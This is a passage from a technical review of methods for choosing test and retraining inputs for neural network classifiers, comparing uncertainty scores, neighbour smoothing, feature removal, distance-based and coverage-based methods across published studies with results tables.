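The likely explanation is that the attacks stopped at different points. For example, the network that separates cats from dogs by a single feature x gives a photograph of a cat at x = 3 a MaxP of 0.95. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes might move the photograph to x = −0.1, where the network predicts "dog" with a MaxP of 0.52. A tester who ranks by MaxP would label it almost immediately. An attack that keeps going might move it to x = −5, where the network predicts "dog" with a MaxP of 0.993, so it would be near the bottom of the list.

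Ma and colleagues say their attacks alter an image repeatedly until the network misclassifies it, which should leave the image just past the decision boundary. Li and colleagues picked one of five attacks at random for each image. Two of them, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that causes an error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of fixed size in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent take many small steps and, as usually implemented, continue after the prediction has changed.

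A mixture of this kind could produce an AUROC of 50%. Suppose images from the two minimal attacks rank above 95% of the correct predictions on average, and images from the other three rank above only 20%. The average over all five attacks is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%.

Other results from the same study fit this explanation:

- CertPri, which ranks first the inputs whose predictions a small disturbance can change, also fell to between 49% and 52% on the three image datasets. It should have done well if most of the adversarial images lay just past a boundary.
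- The attacks on text replace words one at a time and stop when the prediction changes. There MaxP still worked, with an APFD of 75.8% on AGNews and 82.7% on DBPedia.
- On ImageNet-100, MaxP kept an APFD of 84.4%, although the five image attacks were the same. But many of these attacks must have failed. The best method's APFD of 85.1% means that at most 30% of the pool were errors, so the network got at least about half of the attacked images right.

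Li and colleagues do not report MaxP separately for each attack, so the explanation remains an inference. Running the same attack with and without early stopping and comparing the two rankings would test it directly.

Attacks that make minimal changes to an image can be hard to detect too, if the correct predictions in the pool are also close to a boundary. Ma and colleagues compared the final images from each attack with the intermediate images produced along the way, most of which the network still classified correctly. MaxP's correlation with misclassification was 0.66 to 0.71 for FGSM and 0.44 to 0.66 for Carlini–Wagner, which makes smaller changes. Dropout variance had a lower correlation on the Carlini–Wagner images, 0.06 to 0.53.

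Weiss and Tonella chose corrupted inputs over adversarial ones. They argue that most attacks make the smallest change that produces an error, so the right class keeps a fairly high probability. This gives scores computed from the output probabilities an unfair advantage over methods such as neuron coverage. They add that adversarial changes depend on the network's internals and do not represent the inputs a deployed system receives. As evidence, they note that the Gini score got over 98% in the original DeepGini experiments with adversarial digits, but 87.8% on their corrupted digits. Part of that gap comes from the measure, since the DeepGini study used the rescaled APFD and Weiss and Tonella report the raw value.

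### Smoothing over neighbours and removing features

Most remedies look for evidence that the output probabilities leave out. In *nearest-neighbour smoothing*, or NNS, that evidence comes from similar inputs in the same pool. Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, proposed it. For each input x, the method finds the k inputs with the most similar internal representations, averages their class probabilities and mixes the average with the input's own:

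$$\hat{p}(x) = \alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} p(x')$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours. MaxP or any other score can then be computed from the smoothed probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.5 and k = 10.

Smoothing can lower the confidence of a wrong prediction and raise that of a correct one. Suppose the network misclassifies a dog as a cat with a probability of 0.95, but its ten neighbours have an average cat probability of 0.20. Smoothing lowers the dog's cat probability to 0.575. A real cat with a probability of 0.52, whose neighbours average 0.96, rises to 0.74. The misclassified dog now ranks ahead of the real cat, which plain MaxP would have ranked first. Smoothing fails when the network makes the same confident mistake on a whole group of similar inputs, because the neighbours' average is then also high.

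Chen and colleagues' own method, FAST, removes the noisy features that they hold responsible for confident errors. It has four steps:

1. For each class, collect training examples that the network classifies correctly with a probability of at least about 0.9.
2. Set one feature in a late hidden layer to zero and record how far the average probability of the correct class falls. Repeat for every feature.
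3. Mark the features whose removal matters least, for example the lowest 5%, as noise for that class.
4. For each new input, take the network's predicted class, set that class's noisy features to zero, and recompute the probabilities. Rank the inputs by the uncertainty of the new probabilities.

Removing noisy features should lower the confidence of a wrong prediction that depends on them, while hardly changing a correct one. Removing 3–10% of the features generally worked best. Removing many more made the ranking worse because it also removed useful information. Applying the method to an early layer sometimes did worse than leaving the network unchanged. Choosing features by their average output or by how often they activate worked less well than measuring the effect of removing them.

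The evidence for both methods is mixed. The table gives average APFDs from Chen and colleagues, over eight networks on four image datasets, and from Li and colleagues, over six image and text datasets. It also includes Li and colleagues' DuFP.

| Study and data | MaxP | NNS | FAST | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, clean | 83.0% | 83.9% | 85.4% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, corrupted | 71.2% | 72.4% | 73.6% | – |
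| Li and colleagues, clean | 85.4% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.7% |
| Li and colleagues, corrupted | 75.4% | 75.1% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| Li and colleagues, adversarial | 65.7% | 68.1% | 64.3% | 72.4% |

FAST beat MaxP on all eight networks in the study that introduced it, on both clean and corrupted data. In the later study it beat MaxP in only 4 of 18 comparisons, and on clean ImageNet-100 it scored 6 points lower. The results may differ because FAST's recommended settings don't carry over to new networks. A careless implementation is unlikely, because Jialuo Chen, the first author of *FAST*, also co-authored the later study. NNS beat MaxP in 7 of the 18 comparisons, and its only large gains were on adversarial images, such as 58.3% against 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST.

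A tester without labelled data to tune these methods therefore cannot be sure that they will improve on plain MaxP. A tester with a labelled test set can check, but the result may not hold for shifted inputs.

### Distance from the training examples

DuFP, which combines closeness to a boundary with distance from the predicted class, had the most consistent gains under shift. In the last hidden layer, it measures the distance from the new input to one of the nearest training examples of each class, roughly the seventh nearest for Fashion-MNIST. Call this distance $r_{pred}$ for the predicted class and $r_{rival}$ for the strongest competitor. If all classes have the same number of training examples, the two parts of the method rank inputs by

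$$\text{ambiguity: } \frac{r_{pred}}{r_{rival}} \qquad\qquad \text{atypicality: } r_{pred}$$

An input at distance 1.0 from its predicted class and 1.1 from the rival class has an ambiguity ratio of 0.91. A second input, at distances 3 and 6, has a ratio of 0.50, so ambiguity alone would rank it lower, but atypicality ranks it higher because it is far from both classes. Softmax can give this kind of input an unjustifiably high MaxP, and the combined score can still move it up the ranking. DuFP computes the combined score by taking logarithms of the two scores, rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 over the pool, and adding them with the weights given earlier.

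On corrupted data, DuFP beat MaxP on all six datasets, by 0.6 to 2.4 points of APFD. It gained much more on the adversarial images where MaxP did poorly, with 15 points on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and 6 on CIFAR-10. These larger gains would be expected if the attacks had moved those images far from the training examples while keeping MaxP high. But DuFP's APFD of 55.6% on CIFAR-10 is still poor, as a perfect ranking would have reached about 70% if every attack succeeded.

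Distances help only if the network's internal representation places unusual inputs far from typical ones. If a misclassified input lands in the middle of the wrong class's examples, both parts of the score will indicate that it is safe.

### Comparing versions of the network

Another way to find unreliable predictions is to compare the network with other versions of itself. NCIP, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses copies saved during training. If $p^{(m)}$ are the class probabilities from copy m and $p^{(T)}$ those from the finished network, the method averages the difference over the M copies:

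$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left|p_c^{(m)} - p_c^{(T)}\right|$$

With two classes, the inner half-sum is how far the probability of one class has moved. If the finished network gives an input a cat probability of 0.95 and three earlier copies gave 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the instability is (0 + 0.35 + 0.55)/3 = 0.30. MaxP would rank this input near the bottom. An input with a probability of 0.55 in every copy has an instability of zero. NCIP puts instability and one minus the margin on a common scale and adds them, so an uncertain but stable prediction drops down the list, but not to the end.

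Liu and colleagues base their choice of copies on *neural collapse*, a pattern late in training in which the examples of each class bunch together and the classes spread out evenly. They measure how evenly the weights for the different classes are spread in each saved copy, and choose 30 copies that differ as much as possible on this measure, always including the finished network. In the two networks they examined closely, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, the outputs for misclassified inputs changed more between copies than those for correctly classified inputs. NCIP outperformed competing methods by 1.5–16.6% over the whole ranking and by 4.9–20.6% among the first 500 inputs, so it helps most when the budget is small.

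*MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, in which developers take a trained network and train it further on a smaller dataset for a new purpose. It builds on the observation that the original and fine-tuned networks behave alike on many inputs. Where they disagree, fine-tuning has moved a decision boundary, and mistakes are more likely. MetaSel is a separate model that uses the outputs of both networks, and the differences between them, to estimate the probability that the fine-tuned network is wrong.

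The experiments covered 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, with weak, medium and strong shifts from the original data to the new data, and budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the pool. MetaSel found more errors than any of the ten competing methods, which included MaxP, margin, the Gini score and NNS. Its average relative gain in test-relative coverage over the most frequent runner-up was 28% to 56%, where a rise from 0.50 to 0.64 counts as 28%. These gains are large compared with those of the other remedies, but MetaSel solves an easier problem because it has a second network to compare against, and someone who receives only the fine-tuned network cannot use it.

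### Errors that every version shares

Comparing the original network with the fine-tuned one and every saved copy cannot expose a mistake that they all make with confidence. Checking a prediction against its neighbours cannot expose an error that all the neighbours support. To find out whether such errors are common, a tester has to label a random sample of confident predictions. If 300 randomly chosen predictions with a MaxP above 0.99 are all correct, the error rate in that group is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no errors in 300 predictions only about 5% of the time. If several are wrong, the tester has found a weakness that a ranking by uncertainty would have placed last.

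## Do uncertain inputs make better retraining data?

Once people have labelled the inputs that a tester chose, a developer can add them to the training data and retrain the network. The inputs most likely to expose errors do not always improve the network most. A label's value for retraining depends on how many future predictions it corrects, and training on some errors corrects none.

Suppose a digit classifier has trouble with two kinds of digit, each making up 5% of the inputs it will receive. The first is digits written with a thick marker, which were rare in the training data. The network gets 40% of them wrong, with a MaxP of about 0.60, and retraining on a few hundred labeled examples would cut the error rate to 10%. The second is scrawls that could be a 4 or a 9. The network gets 50% of these wrong, with a MaxP of 0.50, and more training won't help. A tester who labels the inputs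 with the lowest MaxP first will start with the scrawls and find more errors, but retraining on the marker digits would raise overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

Ambiguous inputs can also do harm, because if the person labelling a scrawl guesses wrong, the network trains on a false label. People probably make the most labelling mistakes on inputs that also confuse the network, so a batch of uncertain inputs is likely to contain more wrong labels than a random batch. Outliers can waste labels even when the labels are correct. A photograph that is mostly lens flare may get a low MaxP, and the network can learn its label, but few future photographs will look like it.

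Dropout variance and mutual information are meant to give ambiguous inputs low scores, so they should avoid some of this waste. If they do, their performance relative to MaxP should be better in retraining than it was in finding faults.

### The retraining loop

David Lewis and William Gale introduced the name uncertainty sampling in 1994, for a method of choosing which texts people should label to train a text classifier. In 2017 Gal, Islam and Ghahramani applied dropout-based scores, including BALD, to image classifiers in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. Both belong to active learning, whose standard cycle Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, describe roughly as follows:

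1. Train a model on a small labelled set.
2. Score every input in the unlabelled pool with that model.
3. Label a batch of the highest-ranked inputs and move them to the training set.
4. Train the model again, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

In step 4 the developer can either continue training the existing network or start from scratch. Ma and colleagues started from scratch because training algorithms usually take smaller steps as training goes on, so inputs added later have less influence than the original ones.

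Test input selection usually involves only one round of selecting, labelling and retraining. *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes it as labelling one batch for a well-trained network and training for a few more epochs (passes through the training data).

### Gains early in training

Ma and colleagues tested repeated selection and retraining on the eight network-dataset pairs from their fault-finding study. They started with 10,000 random training images and treated the rest as an unlabelled pool (50,000 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 40,000 for CIFAR-10). In each round they added the 5,000 images that a score ranked first, retrained, and measured accuracy on the 10,000 test images. They continued until the pool was empty and ran the whole procedure three times. Every method finished with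 the same training set, so the methods could differ only in how quickly accuracy rose.

After three rounds of retraining on Fashion-MNIST, choosing images by dropout variance had raised WLeNet's accuracy by 2.2 points. The best coverage method, which favours images that activate neurons no training image had activated, had raised it by 1.5 points. Training on the whole pool raised it by 3 points, so with 30% of the labels, dropout variance achieved almost three quarters of the possible gain and coverage achieved half. For NetInNet on CIFAR-10, the gains after three rounds were 8.4 points with dropout variance and 6.9 with the same coverage method, out of a possible 10.4.

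Coverage did about as well as random choice in these experiments, so the figures also roughly show the advantage over random choice. However, there were only three repetitions, and Ma and colleagues report a variance between them of below 0.00001, which means the standard deviation could be as high as 0.3 points. A lead of 0.7 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. They also recorded each network's best test accuracy over all epochs, which inflates the results for every method.

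The uncertainty scores gave similar results, but breaking ties in divergence or variance by MaxP raised accuracy slightly faster on five of the eight pairs. Ma and colleagues call the extra gain insignificant. Ties matter because the batches are large. If 94% of a pool of 50,000 digits tied, the same share as on the MNIST test set with WLeNet's vote divergence, only 3,000 digits would have distinct scores, and the other 2,000 in a batch of 5,000 would be picked arbitrarily from the tied ones.

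### Gains for a fully trained network

Weiss and Tonella studied what a developer gains by choosing extra training data for a network already trained on its full training set. They split each test set in half, chose a fifth of the inputs in one half (about 1,000 digits for MNIST), retrained the network with them, and measured accuracy on the other half. For corrupted data, they chose the same number from pools of ordinary and corrupted inputs. They repeated this for 100 networks and compared every method with random choice.

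The table gives the results in percentage points. The last two columns show how much larger the gains were with MaxP and dropout votes than with random choice.

| Data | Accuracy before | Gain from random choice | Extra gain, MaxP | Extra gain, dropout votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.15% | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.16% | 0.26 | 0.04 | – |
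| IMDB | 83.72% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 93.68% | 1.84 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 72.17% | 3.03 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 64.74% | 0.92 | 0.42 | – |
| IMDB, corrupted | 80.28% | 1.17 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On ordinary data, the extra gain was at most 0.29 points. For MNIST, 0.04 points is two images out of 5,000. On corrupted data, the extra gain reached 1.53 points.

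Dropout votes beat MaxP in all four image comparisons, although they had found fewer faults on ordinary images. The theory predicts this, but the leads are small, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant differences among the uncertainty scores.

The results for surprise adequacy are stronger evidence that finding faults and choosing training data are different tasks. On corrupted MNIST, the distance-based version had an APFD of only 69.7%, against 88.1% for MaxP, but it was nearly as good at choosing training data, with an extra gain of 0.80 points against 0.90. On corrupted film reviews, it found fewer faults than MaxP, but retraining on the inputs it chose gave a larger gain, 0.48 points against 0.38.

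### Why the two studies look so different

Ma and colleagues report improvement up to twice as fast as with random choice, while Weiss and Tonella describe the gains as marginal. Most of the difference comes from the set-up:

| | Ma and colleagues | Weiss and Tonella |
|---|---|---|
| Training data at the start | 10,000 images | The full training set |
| Pool | 40,000–50,000 images | Half of the test set |
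| Labels added | 5,000 a round | About 1,000 images, once |
| Comparison in the main figures | Best coverage method | Random choice |
| Repetitions | 3 | 100 |

Adding 15,000 images to a training set of 10,000 can change a network a great deal, but adding 1,000 to 60,000 can't unless the network has hardly seen images of that kind. Adding randomly chosen ordinary Fashion-MNIST images brought no gain, so a better selection method had almost no room to help.

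The two studies agree quite closely in the cases where there was room for improvement. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST images, random choice gained 3.03 points and MaxP gained 4.47, or 48% more. In the WLeNet experiment, variance gained 47% more than coverage. MaxP's relative advantage on the other corrupted datasets was between 32% and 49%, and variance's advantage on CIFAR-10 was 22%. A developer might therefore expect uncertain inputs to yield between a fifth and a half more improvement than the same number of random ones. Whether the extra improvement is worthwhile depends on how much random inputs would yield.

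### When most of the pool is unfamiliar

Uncertainty scores gave their largest gains on corrupted data, but only about half of each of those pools was corrupted. Hu and colleagues varied the corrupted share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained two networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then shifted the images in eight ways, such as rotating them, changing their brightness or applying an adversarial attack. They selected 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of a pool of 10,000 images for retraining.

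They first checked how best to retrain. With an entirely shifted pool and a budget of 10%, training on the selected inputs alone raised accuracy on shifted data by 29.7 points, averaged over all their datasets and selection methods. It also lowered accuracy on the original data by 27.4 points, because the network lost much of what it had learned. Training on the selected inputs together with the original training data raised accuracy on shifted data by 25.9 points and left accuracy on the original data unchanged, so they used the combined data from then on.

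The next experiment compared six selection methods, including random choice. Each mixture had 192 comparisons (three datasets, two networks, eight kinds of shift and four budgets). The table counts how often each method ranked in the top three. An average method would do so 96 times.

| Share of the pool that is shifted | Entropy | Gini score | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 | 43 | 162 |
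| 70% | 56 | 70 | 141 |
| 40% | 104 | 129 | 83 |
| 10% | 159 | 166 | 30 |
| 0% | 112 | 106 | 72 |

Choosing inputs by uncertainty score was clearly better than random choice when a small part of the pool was unfamiliar, and clearly worse when most of it was. When few inputs are unfamiliar, the scores pick them out, and they are the ones worth learning. When most are unfamiliar, Hu and colleagues argue, retraining requires a representative sample of the new data, which the most uncertain inputs are not. Entropy and the Gini score also picked far more inputs from some classes than from others, and the variance of their class counts was about twice that of random choice.

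Results for individual datasets suggest that the network's accuracy on the pool matters more than the share of shifted inputs. When every input in the pool was shifted, the networks correctly classified only 29–36% of MNIST images and 20–23% of Fashion-MNIST images. On these two datasets, random choice was among the best three methods in 123 of 128 comparisons, and entropy in 6. The CIFAR-10 networks still classified about half the shifted images correctly. Random choice and the Gini score did about equally well there, ranking among the best three in 39 and 36 of 64 comparisons. When a network gets four out of five inputs wrong, a random batch consists mostly of errors, and the network's probabilities contain little information about which errors matter.

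### Choosing differently for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Hu and colleagues built a method on these findings, which they call distribution-aware test selection, or DAT. It treats the two kinds of input separately:

1. Train a detector that gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and split the pool into familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
2. Divide the budget between the two groups, with an upper limit on the share that goes to familiar inputs.
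3. From the familiar group, take the inputs with the highest Gini scores.
4. From the unfamiliar group, draw a random set 1,000 times. Keep the set whose predicted classes are closest in proportion to those of the test set.

On entirely shifted pools, DAT was among the best three of seven methods in 152 of 192 comparisons. Random choice was among the best three in 136, summed over the three datasets, so most of DAT's success there comes from being a random sample with better class balance. But when only 10% of the pool was shifted, DAT was among the best three 61 times, compared with 150 times each for entropy and the Gini score.

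A likely reason is the limit in step 2, which Hu and colleagues set by experiment to 1% of the budget for MNIST, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 30% for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, DAT therefore hardly used uncertainty and used nearly the whole budget on inputs it classed as unfamiliar, even if there were few of them.

The detector also has to be trained on examples of unfamiliar data. For the images, Hu and colleagues made these examples with the same eight alterations they used to shift the pool. A developer who doesn't know in advance how the new data will differ would probably get a less accurate detector.

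DAT also did well on natural distribution shifts. When IMDB classifiers were applied to customer reviews and to film reviews from other sources, retraining on inputs chosen by DAT raised accuracy about half a point more than using entropy or the Gini score, and 1.1 points more than random choice. Classifiers of newsgroup posts were applied to posts from ten groups that were absent from their training data, and got between 0% and 7% right before retraining. After retraining, DAT beat random choice by 4.8 points, entropy by 9.9 and the Gini score by 11.1. Random choice therefore beat both uncertainty scores by at least five points, which fits the pattern in the image results. The network had not been trained on any examples of these classes, so its probabilities were divided among the wrong answers.

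### When few labels exist

Uncertainty scores can also fail in this way when a network is inaccurate because it has had little training data. Hu and colleagues tested this with iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras and sorted into 182 categories. The pool of images to choose from came from cameras not in the training data. A network trained on all 129,809 training images got 71% of the new photographs right, and the Gini score worked well for choosing more training images. Networks trained on 1,000 or 2,000 images got 33% and 36% right, and for these, entropy and the Gini score did much worse than random choice. Averaged over the experiments, random choice beat both scores by about seven percentage points of accuracy or more.

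With 1,000 training images, the average category has five or six examples and some probably have none. The boundaries between classes then depend mostly on which images happened to be in the training set, so inputs near those boundaries are not especially informative. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists it, along with large batches and distribution shift, as a condition under which selection methods can do no better than random choice, or do worse.

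Uncertainty sampling can work even when it starts with few labelled examples. In *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026), it began with only 50 and needed 935 on average to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 2,500. The uncertainty scores came from an approximate Bayesian treatment of the network's last layer, and a deep ensemble did about as well. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because this network predicted a number, a physical property of the crystal, so the first 50 examples could not leave out a class.

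More often the gain is small at first and grows. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), MaxP led random choice by 0.6 points of accuracy (54.5% to 53.9%) after a quarter of the labelling rounds and by 1.5 points (63.4% to 61.9%) at the end. BALD, which ranks inputs by mutual information, ended at 62.8%. Its finish behind MaxP counts against the theoretical advantage of dropout-based scores.

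### A large replication

Gonsior and colleagues ran the largest test of active learning so far, with more than 4.5 million experiments on 92 datasets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Each experiment started with one labelled example per class and added between 1 and 100 labels at a time. The models were small neural networks, support vector machines and random forests.

Only strategies based on margin beat random choice overall. MaxP and entropy did almost as well, and on most datasets the strategies differed by less than one percentage point. No strategy did well on every dataset.

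Margin's lead over MaxP is hard to interpret. On two-class datasets the two scores rank inputs in the same order, so a real advantage can come only from datasets with more classes. Part of the lead may come from differences between software implementations. Gonsior and colleagues tested several public implementations of the same strategies and found that the choice of implementation could matter more than the choice of strategy. They also scored a run as zero if it crashed or took too long, which penalises unreliable code.

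Their data also help to explain why earlier studies contradict one another. When they ranked the strategies on random subsets of their experiments, subsets of fewer than about 2,000 experiments often gave quite different rankings. From about 4,000, the rankings agreed well with the full results, but many published comparisons are smaller than that. Random choice is also a noisy baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* cites a finding that the reported performance of random choice varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, and recommends repeating the random baseline several times.

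These experiments did not include pretrained models, which learn general features from a large dataset before they are trained on the task's labels. Such a model could pass through the cold-start phase sooner, which would favour uncertainty sampling. Gonsior and colleagues cite mixed results for text classifiers. Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2022) found that choosing inputs by entropy beat random choice on several datasets with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Ghose and Nguyen (2024) found that no strategy consistently beat random choice.

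## Is it better to choose diverse inputs?

A tester who labels only the most uncertain inputs may keep finding the same mistake. If a digit classifier confuses closed-top fours with nines, those fours probably all lie near the same class boundary and get a similar, low MaxP. Labelling 100 of them uncovers 100 faults but shows the tester only one weakness in the network. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *DeepGD* with two sets of ten inputs. They consider a set with four faults, each with a different cause, a better test than a set with seven faults, several of them nearly alike.

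Diversity-based selection looks for inputs that differ from one another. Its weakness is that a good network classifies most inputs correctly, so most inputs in a varied set reveal no errors. Hybrid methods look for inputs that the network is uncertain about and that also differ from one another.

For example, suppose a tester can label three of the following seven digits. The two features stand for measurements that a network extracts from each image.

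| Input | Image | MaxP | Features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 with a closed top | 0.42 | 0.9, 0.1 | 9 (wrong) |
| B | 4 with a closed top | 0.44 | 0.9, 0.2 | 9 (wrong) |
| C | 4 with a closed top | 0.45 | 0.8, 0.1 | 9 (wrong) |
| D | 1 with a long flag | 0.52 | 0.1, 0.8 | 7 (wrong) |
| E | 5 with a curled tail | 0.58 | 0.5, 0.5 | 6 (wrong) |
| F | ordinary 3 | 0.75 | 0.2, 0.2 | 3 (right) |
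| G | very thick 8 | 0.98 | 1.0, 1.0 | 8 (right) |

Ranking by MaxP picks A, B and C, which are three faults of one type. A tester who cares only about diversity might start with A and keep adding the digit farthest from those already chosen. That adds D and then G, but the model classifies G correctly, so the tester finds two faults of two types. A mixed rule goes down the MaxP ranking but skips any digit within 0.2 of one already chosen. It picks A, D and E, which are three faults of three types.

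### How are faults grouped into types?

To compare methods by the number of fault types they find, researchers need a way to decide which faults belong together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use a procedure from an earlier study by the same group, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021):

1. Run every misclassified image through VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and record the features it extracts.
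2. Add two more features, the true class and the predicted class.
3. Compress the features into fewer dimensions.
4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing to know how many there are.
5. Check the groups with standard quality measures and by eye.

Each group, or cluster, counts as one fault type. In the DeepGD study, six pairs of network and dataset had between 85 and 187 fault types each. The 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 had 187 and was 83% accurate, so it made about 1,700 errors on 10,000 test images, or roughly nine per type.

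The count depends on the assumption, stated in the 2021 study, that faults in different clusters come from different problems in the network. *TopoMap* (2025), which describes another way of dividing up test inputs, also calls this an assumption. The retraining check by Zhang and colleagues gives it some support, but training on one cluster also improved results on the others, so the fault types are not fully separate.

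The clusters also depend on which inputs have similar VGG-16 features. VGG-16 was trained on colour photographs, and researchers have to enlarge greyscale digits and copy their single channel before it can process them. The network under test may misclassify two digits with similar VGG-16 features for different reasons. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so a one-off error may not count as a type of error.

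A simpler definition needs no clustering. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), a study of ranking adversarial inputs, defines a fault's type by its true class and its predicted class, so a 7 misread as a 1 and a 1 misread as a 7 are different types. Ten classes give 10 × 9 = 90 possible types. Anyone can reproduce this count, but it is coarse, because a 7 misread as a 1 has the same type whether it is blurred or lacks a top bar.

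### Neuron coverage

Testers can use neuron coverage, the share of neurons that an input activates, to choose inputs in two ways. They can rank inputs by how many neurons each one activates, or add inputs greedily, each time taking the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

Only the greedy version aims for diversity. Suppose input 1 activates neurons 1 to 4 of a six-neuron network, input 2 activates neurons 1 to 3, and input 3 activates neurons 5 and 6. Ranking the inputs by how many neurons each activates gives the order 1, 2, 3. The greedy version gives 1, 3, 2, because input 2 activates no neurons that input 1 doesn't.

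Other versions change what counts as covered. Boundary coverage counts only activations outside the range seen during training, and *k*-multisection coverage divides that range into k segments and counts the segments reached.

None of these finds faults reliably. Weiss and Tonella report APFDs for eight coverage rankings on each of four datasets. On ordinary data the scores ran from 26.5% to 60.1%, with most near the 50% of a random order, while MaxP scored 70.8% to 98.2%. The 26.5% means that the reviews activating the most neurons in the IMDB classifier were mostly ones it got right. Reversing that ranking would give an APFD of 73.5%, the same as MaxP scored on those reviews, so the number of active neurons was apparently a good stand-in for confidence in that network. On other networks it was not, and a tester without labels cannot know whether to start with the inputs that activate the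 most neurons or the fewest.

Li and colleagues found the same inconsistency. Single neuron coverage had an APFD of 28.1% on clean DBPedia articles and 67.0% on clean house numbers. On house numbers with adversarial images mixed in, it scored 69.4%, the highest of any method they tested, while MaxP scored 50.3%. They suggest that adversarial changes happen to activate rarely used neurons. But the score was almost as high on clean house numbers, so the network or the dataset probably explains most of the high score.

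The greedy version scored between 49.3% and 50.9% in all 18 of their settings. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that a few inputs often reach maximum coverage. After that, no other input adds coverage, so the order of the remaining thousands is arbitrary.

Greedy addition did help with retraining. Weiss and Tonella compared coverage methods with random choice on pools that mixed ordinary and corrupted images:

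| Coverage method | MNIST, singly | MNIST, greedily | Fashion-MNIST, singly | Fashion-MNIST, greedily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold | −0.86 | +0.03 | −0.62 | +0.33 |
| Boundary coverage | −1.05 | +0.26 | −0.93 | +0.71 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy on corrupted test images, relative to random choice. Adding inputs greedily turned a loss into a gain in all four cases, which suggests that variety matters for training data. The gains were still less than half those from MaxP.

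Coverage may not measure diversity. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) points out that a test set of mostly corner cases can be diverse but have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary cases untested. Altering a few images many times can also produce a set that looks diverse in the network's activations.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how unlike the training data an input's activations are, in 2019 in two forms. Write a(x) for the activations that input x produces in a chosen hidden layer, and $T_c$ for the training inputs of the class that the network predicts for x. The likelihood form estimates how densely the training inputs of that class surround x:

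$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i \in T_c} K_H\big(a(x) - a(x_i)\big)\right)$$

$K_H$ is a Gaussian function, which is large when two inputs have similar activations and falls towards zero as the activations diverge. The sum is small for an input unlike the training data, so the input's surprise is high. Ma and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign and logarithm, so a high value in their version would mean a familiar input.

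The distance form compares two distances. Let $x_a$ be the training input of the predicted class closest to x, and $x_b$ the training input of any other class closest to $x_a$. Then

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a) - a(x_b)\rVert}$$

This is the definition in the journal version of Ma and colleagues' study. In their 2019 preprint, $x_b$ is the closest input of another class to x itself, and the denominator is the distance from x to $x_b$. The two versions can give very different values for inputs far from all training data. If x is 10 units from $x_a$ and 10.5 units from the nearest input of another class, and those two training inputs are 4 units apart, the journal version gives 10/4 = 2.5 and the preprint version gives 10/10.5 = 0.95. So x is highly surprising under the journal version, while the preprint version mainly measures whether x is closer to one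 class than to another.

The reported results also differ. In the preprint, distance-based surprise had almost no Kendall correlation with misclassification, at 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 on Fashion-MNIST. In the journal version, the correlation was 0.266 for the ten-layer CIFAR-10 network and 0.29 to 0.32 for the three Fashion-MNIST networks. MaxP's correlation was 0.365 on the CIFAR-10 network.

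The change in the results is more likely to come from the software than from the definition. For the preprint, Ma and colleagues wrote their own code for surprise adequacy, and for the journal version they used the code that its inventors had published. The definition is probably not the main cause, because DuFP's ambiguity score is also a ratio of the distances from x to two classes, much like the preprint formula, and it finds faults well. Ma and colleagues don't explain the change, so this is a guess.

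Testers can rank inputs by surprise or choose inputs that cover a range of surprise values, as they can with neuron activations. Surprise coverage divides the range into equal intervals and adds inputs greedily until every interval contains one. This spreads the chosen inputs over levels of surprise but does not ensure that the inputs themselves vary, because two completely different inputs can have the same surprise.

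Raw surprise is the better way to find faults. On MNIST, Weiss and Tonella found an APFD of 92.5% for the raw distance form and roughly 65% for the coverage version. The raw form still did worse than MaxP on all four of their ordinary datasets:

| Data | Distance-based surprise | MaxP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 70.8% |
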